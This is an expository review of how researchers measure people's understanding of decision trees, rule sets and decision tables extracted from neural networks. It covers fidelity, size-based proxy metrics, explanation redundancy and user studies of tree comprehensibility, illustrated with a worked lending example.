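# Measuring how well people understand decision trees, rule sets and decision tables extracted from neural networks

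## What an extracted model is and what it means to understand it

An extracted model is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a decision table that researchers build to reproduce the outputs of a trained neural network. The network is a long list of numerical weights, and even someone who has all of them can rarely work out which attributes led to an output or how they combined. A tree or a handful of rules is expressed in terms of the problem, such as income, debts or blood pressure. An extracted model is also called a surrogate model, and *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual justification for using one: if it is similar enough to the opaque model, people can interpret it in the opaque model's place.

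People can use an extracted model to understand a network only if the model matches the network and they understand the model. Researchers have a standard measure of the match but no agreed measure of understanding, and many assume that people understand the model because it is a tree.

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) lists several reasons for wanting a readable copy of a network. Users of a diagnostic system want to check how it reaches its conclusions before they rely on it. Scientists want to know which regularities a network has found in their data, and sometimes people only need an explanation of a single decision. Craven argued for copying a tree from a network instead of growing one directly from the data because networks predict better on some problems, and the copied tree can keep part of that advantage.

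An earlier experiment in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) supports him. The paper presented Trepan, an algorithm that feeds cases to the network, records the outputs, and grows a tree that fits those outputs instead of the true answers. Since the network gives an output for any input, Trepan can also generate artificial cases when it runs short of data deep in the tree. On records of 303 heart patients, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and the Trepan tree 81.8%. A tree grown directly from the data by C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, classified 71.0% correctly. The approach has changed little since. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how methods for finding optimal trees and rule lists could produce surrogates once the network's outputs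 replace the true labels.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A model's accuracy is the share of cases for which it gives the correct answer. An extracted model's fidelity is the share for which it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a lender has records showing which of 100 past borrowers repaid. The network's predictions were correct for 90 of them, and two analysts each extract a decision tree from the network.

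| | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about the borrower | 90 | 87 | 90 |
| Same output as the network | – | 95 | 80 |
| Same output on the network's 10 errors | – | 9 | 0 |

Tree A disagrees with the network on five borrowers. The network was right about four of them and wrong about one, so the tree's score is 90 − 4 + 1 = 87. Tree B makes ten errors, as the network does, but on ten different borrowers, so the two disagree on 20. Tree B predicts as well as the network but describes it poorly, and it can't show why the network misjudged the ten borrowers it got wrong. For this kind of reason, *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rule lists, reports fidelity separately for the cases that the network gets wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests simple rules as descriptions of large networks for tabular data, also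 requires case-by-case agreement in addition to similar accuracy.

A tree's accuracy and its agreement with the network also differ on real data. When the task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a gene starts being copied, Craven and Shavlik's tree classified 87.6% of the test cases correctly but agreed with its own network on only 85.7%.

A high fidelity score can also be easy to get. If the network approves 95 applicants in 100, a tree with a single leaf that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* addresses this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) records another remedy, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class.

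High fidelity to the network also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The same caution applies to trees, although the figures don't carry over because these were linear models of a numerical quantity.

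### One lending rule in three formats

Suppose a lender's network approves a loan if the applicant either has an income above 30,000 and no unpaid debts, or owns a home and has a guarantor. These four yes-or-no attributes make 16 possible kinds of applicant, and the network approves seven of them. Suppose also that the three models below were extracted perfectly, so they all have a fidelity of 100% and differ only in form.

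As a **rule set**:

- If income is above 30,000 and there are no unpaid debts, approve.
- If the applicant owns a home and has a guarantor, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The reader checks the applicant against both rules, in any order. One match is enough for approval, and an applicant may well match both. A rule list looks similar, but an "else" joins the rules and the reader stops at the first match. The outcome here is the same because both rules lead to approval. Order matters only where overlapping rules lead to different outcomes.

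As a **tree**:

- Income above 30,000?
  - Yes → Unpaid debts?
    - No → approve
    - Yes → Owns a home?
      - No → refuse
      - Yes → Has a guarantor?
        - Yes → approve
        - No → refuse
  - No → Owns a home?
    - No → refuse
    - Yes → Has a guarantor?
      - Yes → approve
      - No → refuse

The reader starts at the top and follows one branch down to a leaf, answering two to four questions. The tree has seven leaves, and the questions about home and guarantor appear twice because applicants can qualify by the second route whatever their answer to the first question. *Decision diagrams in machine learning* (Mues, Baesens and colleagues, 2004) lists this repetition of identical subtrees among the main drawbacks of trees, because it can make them too large for the experts who have to validate them. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule (*ReasonX*, 2026), so the tree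 is equivalent to seven rules, while the rule set has two and a default.

A **decision table** is a grid for describing decision situations. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) uses decision tables for credit risk.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 30,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
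| Unpaid debts | no | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Owns a home | – | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Has a guarantor | – | yes | no | – | yes | no | – |
| **Outcome** | approve | approve | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

The reader finds the column that fits the applicant and reads the outcome at the bottom. A dash means the attribute makes no difference. The table is single-hit, which means exactly one column fits each applicant. The full table would have 16 columns, but merging those that differ only in an irrelevant attribute leaves seven.

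Some extraction methods combine several conditions in a single test. Trepan uses m-of-n conditions, which hold when at least m of n listed conditions hold. An analyst could replace everything above with one line: approve if at least two of the four favourable conditions hold. But that line matches the network on only 12 of the 16 kinds of applicant. For example, it approves a home owner on a good income who has unpaid debts and no guarantor, while the network refuses that person. An oblique rule also gives each attribute its own weight, so the reader has to add up a score and compare it with a threshold.

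### Four senses of understanding

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Someone understands the model in this sense if they can work out that the answer is "refuse" for an applicant who earns 35,000, has unpaid debts, owns a home and has no guarantor.

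Understanding the whole model is different from understanding a single prediction. For example, the rule set contains the statement that every home owner with a guarantor gets a loan, but a reader of the tree has to check three leaves to confirm it. Researchers don't consistently distinguish these two kinds of understanding. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al., 2016) quotes one definition that concerns the logic behind a prediction and another that concerns how well people understand the classifier.

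The applicant is likely to care most about what would change the outcome. Paying off the debts or finding a guarantor would do it. Thresholds in a tree can provide this kind of answer directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) shows a tree for mortgage default that always predicts "no default" above a credit score of 748.

Finally there is the matter of whether anyone believes the model. A loan officer could apply the lending rule without a single slip and still object that a guarantor should not cancel out unpaid debts. Fürnkranz and colleagues keep plausibility, meaning how convincing and acceptable a model is to its user, apart from comprehensibility. Their example of the gap is a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, which anybody can apply and nobody should accept. (Strictly, they use it to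 illustrate conflict with prior knowledge, which they call a lack of justifiability and treat as ruling out plausibility.)

The best-known attempt to define the first two senses is simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests that for a person to understand a model fully, they should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. A full decision tree of depth ten, for example, contains 1,023 tests, but a prediction for any one applicant uses only ten of them.

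Lipton concludes that no format is inherently readable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact network. The lending rule makes this plausible. A network with two hidden units can compute it. One unit switches on when income is high and there are no debts, the other when there is a home and a guarantor, and the output is "approve" if either is on. This takes 13 numbers, four of them zero. A patient reader could follow this network with pencil and paper, but not a tree with a thousand leaves. Networks in use are far bigger, though, and training seldom produces such simple weights. Lipton is also arguing about what "transparent" could mean, and he reports no test with readers.

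### Tasks and measurements

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) separate tests of understanding that involve people from those that do not. With people, researchers can study experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, or give lay participants a simplified task that keeps the essentials. Without people, they compute a formal property of the model, such as the depth of a tree, and use it as a proxy for understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the property in question. Extraction research started with formal properties, before such experiments. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted nodes and symbols instead.

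Doshi-Velez and Kim name several simplified tasks. In forward simulation, the participant sees the model and a case and predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In a counterfactual task, the participant says what would have to change for the output to change. Participants can also choose the better of two explanations, which comes closer to measuring plausibility. An inspection task asks whether a general statement about the model is true, like the one about home owners above. Pooling such tasks into a single score is risky. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) combined simulation, counterfactual and error-detection questions in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, a study of group recommendations, and recommended that researchers analyse each task separately.

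*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that even forward simulation has no fixed protocol. Some researchers count correct answers to multiple-choice questions, while others measure how far a participant's estimate is from the model's output. Most experiments on trees, rules and tables draw on four measurements.

**Answer accuracy** is the most direct of them, but people can be right for the wrong reasons. Someone who always answers "refuse" is right about 9 of the 16 kinds of applicant. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had participants predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted charts. Of the 23 best predictors in the group with fully correct highlights, 9 described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

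**Response time** shows effort that accuracy misses, since two readers may both answer correctly while one takes three times as long. But a fast answer can come from haste as well as ease. A reader who sees that the first lending rule fails and answers "refuse" without checking the second will finish sooner than a careful reader.

**Stated confidence** is how sure participants say they are of an answer. It can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, a reader who thinks an applicant must satisfy both lending rules will wrongly refuse six of the seven kinds of applicant that the network approves, and has no reason to feel unsure about any of them.

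A **rating** applies to the model or explanation as a whole, usually as agreement on a five-point scale with a statement such as "I understand how the model works". Ratings are easy to collect and are the natural way to ask whether a model is believable. They are weak evidence that someone can use the model. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between ratings and prediction accuracy was at most 0.24 when averaged over the conditions. Their participants saw highlighted charts, however, and the correlation may be stronger for a tree or a table, which shows the reader the complete rule.

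## Measures computed from the model: counts, depths and path lengths

A proxy metric is a number that researchers compute from the extracted model and use instead of measuring how well people understand it. Most proxy metrics are counts. For a rule set, researchers count the rules or the conditions in them. For a tree, they count the leaves, all the nodes (questions plus leaves), or the questions on the longest path from the top to a leaf, which is the tree's depth. For a decision table, they count the columns. Researchers assume that a model with a lower number is easier to understand. Islam and colleagues, for example, treat a tree with fewer levels as more explainable.

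### One function, several sizes

The lending rule from the previous section shows how much these counts depend on the way the model is written. As a rule set, it has two rules and four conditions, not counting the default. The equivalent tree has 13 nodes (six questions and seven leaves) and a depth of four, and the merged table has seven columns.

The format is only part of the reason. The size of a tree or table also depends on the order of the attributes. If home ownership comes second, after income, both grow from seven to eight. The size of a rule set depends on which outcome the rules describe. Listing the refusals and making approval the default takes four rules, because each must combine one way of failing the income rule (low income or unpaid debts) with one way of failing the guarantor rule (no home or no guarantor).

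| Version of the lending rule | Rules, leaves or columns | Conditions in total | Longest rule or path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set listing approvals | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rule set listing refusals | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Tree or merged table, debts second | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Tree or merged table, home second | 8 | 25 | 4 |
| Table before merging | 16 | 64 | 4 |

A tree's total number of conditions is the sum of its leaf depths, since each path from the top to a leaf is a rule. An analyst could make rule sets look much simpler than trees by quoting two against seven, or make the gap look small by quoting four against seven. Comparing two trees by their leaves is reasonable, but comparing a tree's leaves with a rule set's rules is much harder to justify, because a leaf and a rule are different units.

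Tests that combine several conditions make counting harder still. The rule "approve if at least two of the four favourable conditions hold" can be drawn as a tree with one question and two leaves, but it needs ten leaves if each question tests only one attribute. For this reason, some researchers also count the symbols inside each test. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) mention this option in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* as especially relevant to m-of-n conditions like this one.

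### From depth to average path length

Depth describes the worst case, which may be rare. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, eight reach a leaf of the lending tree after two questions, six after three and only two after four, so the average path is 2.625 questions. This average depends on who applies as well as on the tree. If nearly everyone had a good income and no debts, it would fall towards two.

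*What makes classification trees comprehensible* generalises this idea in two formulas. The simpler one is a weighted sum of the leaf depths:

c₁ = Σ wₗ dₗ

Here dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is a weight that the analyst chooses. If every weight is 1, the lending tree scores 21. If each weight is the share of cases that end at the leaf, the score is the average path length, 2.625. An analyst can also weight by outcome. A lender who only has to justify refusals could give refusal leaves a weight of 1 and approval leaves a weight of 0, for a score of 3 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 12.

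The other formula replaces the depth with the number of branches on offer along the way:

c₂ = Σ wₗ Bₗ

Bₗ is the sum of the branching factors on the path to leaf l, where a question's branching factor is its number of possible answers. Every question in the lending tree has two answers, so c₂ is 42, twice c₁. The same ratio holds for any tree of yes-or-no questions and changes only when some questions have more than two answers. A question about which of four regions an applicant lives in adds one to a path under c₁ and four under c₂.

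Under c₁, every question is equally hard, while under c₂, a question is harder the more answers the reader has to look through. Weighting leaves equally suits an auditor who examines every leaf once, while weighting them by their share of cases suits a clerk who processes applicants as they arrive. Both scores correlate with people's ratings of small trees, but a plain count of leaves correlates more strongly than either.

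Confalonieri and colleagues built on these results to define the syntactic complexity of a tree:

U = α · n/k + (1 − α) · b/k²

Here n is the number of leaves, and b is the number of branches on the paths from the top to all the leaves. The constant k is 5, a coefficient from a regression on the earlier paper's results, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. For the lending tree, the leaf term is 7/5 = 1.4. The branch term is 42/25 = 1.68 if b counts every branch available, as c₂ does, but 21/25 = 0.84 if it counts only the branches a reader follows. With α at 0.5, the tree scores 1.54 or 1.12. The score therefore means little alone, but it can rank trees scored in the same way.

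Confalonieri and colleagues used this measure to compare trees extracted with Trepan with trees that C4.5 grew directly from the data. On heart disease data, the C4.5 trees scored 5.64 and the Trepan trees 3.56. On loan data, the scores were 5.9 and 2.89. These scores call for some caution because k comes from trees with at most 11 leaves, whereas the largest trees in their study had between 21 and 30 questions.

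### Counting the reader's steps

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure that would cover decision trees as well as logistic regression and small neural networks, which have no leaves or branches to count. They ran each model as a program and counted the operations it performed on a given input. They meant this runtime operation count as a proxy for the work a person does when running the model in their head or with a calculator.

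In a tree, each question takes three operations: one to fetch the attribute's value, one to check whether the node is a leaf and one to choose the branch. In their example, an input that reached a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations and one that reached depth 10 took 32. Both figures equal three times the depth plus two. If the same formula holds for the lending tree, classifying an applicant would take 8, 11 or 14 operations, so within a single tree, ranking cases by operation count gives the same order as ranking them by path length.

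The measure adds information only when it is used to compare different kinds of model. A tree's count varies with the input, while a logistic regression or a network has the same count for every input. But the total gives each operation equal weight, so looking up an applicant's income counts as much as multiplying a number by −0.26. It also includes steps that people probably skip, such as checking whether a node is a leaf, which they can see at a glance in a drawn tree. Slack and colleagues then tested the count with 1,000 participants.

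They also point to an older, related measure from software engineering, cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. For a tree of yes-or-no questions, this is the number of questions plus one. The lending tree scores seven, the same as its leaf count.

### Path length for rules

Someone who applies a rule set may have to read rules that turn out not to match, and neither the number of rules nor their average length reflects this. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a metric that does, called CREP (Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability):

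CREP = Σ (conditions in rule r) × (share of training cases that r covers)

For a tree, each path is a rule and CREP is the average path length. For a rule list, each rule's count includes its own conditions and those of all the rules above it, because a reader reaches the third rule only after rejecting the first two. For an unordered rule set, each rule's count includes only its own conditions, but the default rule's count includes the conditions of all the rules.

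In the lending example, the income rule and the guarantor rule each have two conditions and cover four of the 16 kinds of applicant. The default covers nine and is counted as having all four conditions. The unordered set therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.25 = 3.25, with the one kind of applicant that matches both rules counted twice. In the rule list, the income rule has already approved one of the guarantor rule's four kinds of applicant, so the guarantor rule covers only three, and it is now counted as having four conditions. The list scores 0.5 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.5. The tree scores 2.625.

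This reverses the ranking by size. The rule set had two rules against the tree's seven leaves, yet the tree has the lower CREP. The reversal depends on CREP's assumption that a reader checks every condition of a rejected rule, although a rule fails as soon as one condition fails. A reader who stops at the first failed condition checks income, checks debts only if income is high enough, then checks home ownership, and checks for a guarantor only if there is a home. These are the same conditions in the same order as in the tree, so this reader also checks 2.625 conditions on average. Nobody can tell from the model alone which kind of reader is more realistic.

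The choice of metric also affects how real extraction methods rank. The 2024 paper compared five methods on ten datasets. RuleCOSI+, which condenses a large collection of trees into a rule list, produced the fewest rules but had a higher CREP than other methods. Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a neural network, produced slightly more rules than most of the others but had a much lower CREP. The paper concludes that CREP is the appropriate measure, partly because it agrees with the researchers' own close reading of two example rule sets, which involved no outside readers.

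### Redundant tests in a tree

A path can also contain more tests than are needed to justify the outcome. For an applicant with a good income, unpaid debts, a home and a guarantor, the tree applies four tests before it reaches "approve", but it would approve any applicant with a home and a guarantor, whatever their income and debts.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if a smaller set of its conditions already guarantees the outcome. By that definition, five of the seven paths in the lending tree are redundant. The exceptions are "good income, no debts" and "low income, no home". The seven paths contain 21 tests in total, but 14 would be enough to guarantee the same outcomes.

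Izza and colleagues found redundancy like the lending tree's in published trees from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these trees contained unnecessary tests. One path had five tests, of which two were sufficient. They tried all eight combinations of values for the other three attributes, and none changed the prediction. In some trees grown from more complex datasets, the unnecessary attributes on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

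The share of redundant paths varies widely with the data and the learning algorithm. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports results for trees from two algorithms. On mushroom data, 80% of the paths were redundant in the first algorithm's tree and 50% in the second's. On mortality data, the figures were 8% and 61%.

Better learning algorithms can't remove the problem altogether. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of 20 conditions. A correct tree can refuse an applicant only after finding that all 20 conditions fail, so the path to refusal has 20 tests. An applicant who meets only the last condition on that path also goes through 20 tests, although that condition is enough for approval. Izza and colleagues prove that every correct tree for a function of this kind, with m conditions, contains a path of m tests where one is enough.

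They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But someone who has to predict the tree's output still needs to answer all four questions about the applicant above, because nothing in the diagram marks the home and the guarantor as decisive. Path length is a fair measure of that task, though it overstates what the loan officer needs when the applicant asks for a reason. The same paper gives algorithms that remove the unnecessary tests in negligible time, so a lender could easily print the two decisive facts next to the tree. Experiments would have to test whether people find the shorter version easier.

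### Overlapping rules

Rule sets can avoid this repetition, but their rules may overlap, which is a problem when the overlapping rules disagree. Suppose the lender adds a rule to refuse anyone with unpaid debts. The set is still small, with three rules and five conditions. But a home owner with a guarantor and unpaid debts now matches two rules with opposite outcomes, and the reader needs a convention to decide between them. The reader also can't rely on the guarantor rule alone any more, because having a home and a guarantor may not be enough to get the loan.

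Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call this negative overlap. They show that if a rule has no such conflict with any other, its conditions guarantee the outcome. If the rule set has no conflicts and the rule has no redundant conditions, a person can read a minimal explanation directly from the rule. Otherwise, finding one may take heavy computation.

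They then checked what common software produces. In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different outcomes overlapped. These sets had 175 rules on average, but their longest rules had only about three conditions, so they would have looked simple if judged by rule length alone. In rule sets from Boomer, the share was 99%. Extensive overlap is expected there because Boomer uses boosting, which combines many rules to improve accuracy. Both percentages are shares of rule pairs that could conflict on some possible input, not of actual cases in which a conflict arises.

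The same study distinguished two kinds of redundant condition. The first kind is implied by the rest of its own rule. For example, if only adults earn salaries, "age over 10" adds nothing to a rule that already includes "has a salary". The second kind is unnecessary because other rules with the same outcome already cover the cases it excludes. Such conditions were common in classification trees. Of 196 trees from the scikit-learn library, 175 had at least one, and in those trees about a third of all conditions were unnecessary. Trees from software that searches for optimal trees had less redundancy, with 135 of 177 affected and about 10% of their conditions unnecessary.

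### The case against size, and the reply

Researchers have questioned the use of size as the only criterion since at least 1994. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* cites Pazzani (2000) for the observation that learning algorithms that consider comprehensibility at all usually reduce it to complexity, and Freitas (2014) for the drawbacks of doing so. It also cites Elomaa's (1994) warning that this approach can lead to over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

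Over-simplification is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, since the smallest possible model gives the same answer for every case. The 2024 comparison of extraction methods searched automatically for models that were both accurate and small, and had to exclude every one-rule solution as meaningless. A model's size is therefore uninformative unless its fidelity is also reported.

Counts also don't reflect what the conditions are about. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* gives an example from German credit data, where one rule tests whether the credit amount is above or below 10,841.5. The reason for that cut-off is hard to understand. A condition on the state of the applicant's current account, which falls into one of four categories, is much easier to grasp, but each counts as one condition.

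Behavioural data provide a more extreme case. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, discuss a model that predicted personal traits from the Facebook pages people had liked. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking a page called "Curly Fries". A rule with that single condition would be as short as possible, but a reader would still learn very little about why the model works. The rule would also apply to hardly anyone, since users had liked an average of 170 of the 55,814 pages.

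Finally, the size of the whole model may have little to do with the question someone is asking. An applicant with a low income and no home gets an answer from the lending tree after two questions, and would still do so if the other side of the tree had 500 leaves. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* studies question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must reach to answer a given question, and cites Freitas's work as the motivation.

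Despite these objections, size is a practical measure. It takes almost no computation, and two laboratories that agree on what to count will get the same number from the same model. An algorithm can also use it while building the model, when there may be thousands of candidates to compare and testing each one on readers is impractical. Trepan, for example, stops growing a tree when the number of nodes reaches a preset limit. The 2024 comparison treated halving the number of rules as worth four points of AUC, a standard measure of predictive performance. Confalonieri and colleagues similarly defend their formula as a way to keep automatically generated trees from becoming too complex, while accepting that it may not capture precisely how well users understand a tree.

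Limiting a model's size makes sense even without experimental evidence, because nobody will read a thousand rules. Preferring the smaller of two trees is also reasonable if they have the same fidelity, use the same attributes and apply the same kind of test. The case for size is weaker when it becomes the target, because an algorithm rewarded for having few nodes can put more into each one, through m-of-n conditions or oblique rules, and improve its score even if the tree gets harder to read. Other metrics have the same problem, since each leaves out something that a learner could exploit.

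### Extraction papers that report size without readers

Recent work on extraction still often relies on size measures. The 2024 comparison measured interpretability by the number of rules and CREP. Ramon and colleagues limited the complexity of their rules so that people could understand them, then evaluated the rules on fidelity, stability and accuracy. They wrote that they did not explicitly measure comprehensibility because this would require experiments with people.

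Confalonieri and colleagues describe two more examples in their review of related work. Doctor XAI explains predictions about patients with rules taken from a tree, and its developers measured interpretability by the complexity of those rules. ConceptTree is a variant of Trepan that groups related attributes, and its developers reported results on accuracy and fidelity. Neither team directly tested whether people understood the output. The review also describes extraction papers that included user studies, including one by Lakkaraju and colleagues on two-level rule sets. These examples show that the practice persists, but they are too few to show how common it is.

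Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, analyse the complexity of each family of models alongside its reasoning mechanisms and what they call its interpretability dimensions. This describes the models more broadly than complexity alone, but researchers can still do it without testing any readers.

Syntactic complexity alone can be an insufficient measure of how well people understand a tree. Confalonieri and colleagues compared Trepan with a modified version that prefers attributes linked to more general concepts, such as gender over self-employment. The trees' syntactic complexity barely changed, falling from 3.56 to 3.46 on the heart data and from 2.89 to 2.63 on the loan data. The researchers noted that a reduction this small might or might not make a difference to people, and also tested the trees on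 63 participants.

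## Experiments that vary the size and structure of the model

A count of leaves or rules is a useful proxy for how hard a model is to understand only if people do worse, or take longer, as the count rises. To check this, researchers prepare versions of a model that differ in one respect, ask people the same kinds of question about each, and compare the answers. The most detailed experiments of this kind used small decision trees and rule sets. None of these models came from a neural network, but a reader sees only the tree or the rules, so the results probably apply to extracted models of similar size and form.

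### A survey about small trees

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* reports a survey of 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and reptiles. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people answered the first group of questions, and 52 finished the survey (26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists).

The researchers chose animals so that nobody would need specialist knowledge, but someone who reads that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree. They grew the main tree with standard software, made larger ones by changing how much the software pruned, and built the smallest by hand. They also merged some attributes to get questions with three or four possible answers. For example, "lives in water" and "breathes" became one question with three answers.

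Four tasks measured how well people could use the trees. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues had set out the design two years earlier in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*. They based the last three tasks on Craven and Shavlik's reasons for wanting readable models.

| Task | What the respondent did | Questions | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Predicted the tree's output for an animal described by ten attributes | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
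| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant for the animal to get a different class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Judged whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

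"Classify" is a forward simulation task, "explain" is a counterfactual task and "validate" is an inspection task. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a guess is more likely to be right in some tasks than in others. Someone who guesses has an even chance on a yes-or-no statement, about one chance in seven of picking the right class, and much less chance of naming an unusual attribute and its value. The times are not strictly comparable either, because an "explain" answer took one click for every level of the tree that the question involved, while the other tasks took a single click.

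Experience made the most difference on the harder tasks. In "classify", the experts were right 99% of the time, and the students made about three times as many errors, which is still very few. In "explain", the experts scored 96% and the students 83%. In "discover", the experts scored 89% and the students 64%, although the students' median time was only about three seconds longer. The two groups did equally well in "validate". The researchers warn that surveys of students alone could give biased results. A loan officer who has never seen a decision tree may well be closer to the students than to the experts, so which group's results are more relevant depends on who will read the model.

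### Question depth and the number of leaves

The researchers varied the question depth (how far down the tree the reader has to go for an answer), the number of leaves and the number of answers per question. Each comparison used two questions that differed by one step in one of these and matched in the other two. In "classify", the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. Of the three, question depth had the most influence on both response time and rated difficulty.

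Adding leaves also slowed people down, but the statistical evidence was weaker, and the extra leaves made no clear difference on trivial questions, where the answer lay near the top of the tree. The effects of depth and leaves were closer in the "validate" and "discover" tasks, where people have to look at more than a single path of the tree.

Neither factor had much effect on accuracy. Deeper questions produced more errors in every task except "classify", but the increases were not significant. Within this range of sizes, a larger tree therefore mostly slows the reader down. The evidence that deeper questions take longer because they are harder is clearest in "classify". In "explain", deeper questions required more clicks, which would have lengthened answer times even if people had found the questions no harder.

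Negating a statement had a larger effect on respondents than increasing the question depth, the number of leaves or the number of answers per question. They took longer, made more mistakes and reported more difficulty when checking a negated statement than a positive one. For example, "no home owner with a guarantor is refused" means the same as "every home owner with a guarantor gets a loan", but is probably harder to check. The researchers advise avoiding negations in the model itself where possible. Counts of rules and conditions do not capture this effect. Inspection scores also depend on how many negated statements the experimenter included, so comparing scores from different studies is risky.

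### Ratings of whole trees

After the four tasks, the 52 remaining respondents rated 11 trees on a five-level scale from "very easy to comprehend" to "very difficult to comprehend". Each level had a description so that respondents would interpret it the same way. One of the easier levels, for example, meant that the respondent could use the tree after a first reading, remember it easily and explain it to someone else without looking at it. The researchers averaged each tree's ratings and correlated the averages with several measures of the trees.

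| Measure | Correlation with average rating |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Branches along the paths (c₂), weighted by share of cases | 0.94 |
| Branches along the paths (c₂), unweighted | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Sum of leaf depths (c₁), unweighted | 0.74 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Number of answers per question | 0.17 |

The simplest measure was also the best single predictor of how hard people thought a tree was. Of the paper's own two metrics, c₂ predicted this almost as well.

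This ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 11 trees. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.89 to 0.99 for leaves, from 0.65 to 0.97 for unweighted c₂ and from −0.05 to 0.87 for depth. The data are therefore insufficient to establish that leaves are a better measure than c₂, and depth could be anything from useless to quite good.

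Some of the differences also come entirely from trees whose questions have three or four answers. In a tree of yes-or-no questions, the number of nodes is twice the number of leaves minus one, and c₂ is twice c₁. If all 11 trees had been of this kind, nodes and leaves would have correlated equally well with the ratings, and so would c₁ and c₂. The number of leaves is therefore no better a measure than the number of nodes for people who extract only yes-or-no trees.

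Averaging makes the correlations look stronger than they would be for a single reader. Individual ratings were generally within one level of the average, which is a wide margin because no tree's average reached "difficult to comprehend". The number of leaves could predict the average rating of 52 people very well and still predict poorly whether a particular person will find a tree hard.

The survey's two main results are compatible because one concerns response times and the other concerns ratings. Response time depends mostly on how far down the tree the reader has to go to answer the question. Ratings apply to the whole tree, so the total amount of material matters more than the length of any one path. The tree's overall depth is a poor predictor of both, since the longest path may be irrelevant to the question and its length is a poor guide to how much else there is to read.

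The respondents also compared pairs of trees side by side. The researchers scored these answers from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the trees were equally comprehensible. Over 90% preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten, with an average score of 1.92. When both trees had nine leaves but one was two levels deep and the other four, the average was only 0.15. Respondents with a clear preference split evenly between a tree with two answers per question and one with three. Opposite preferences cancel out in an average, which may be why the number of answers per question seems to matter so little.

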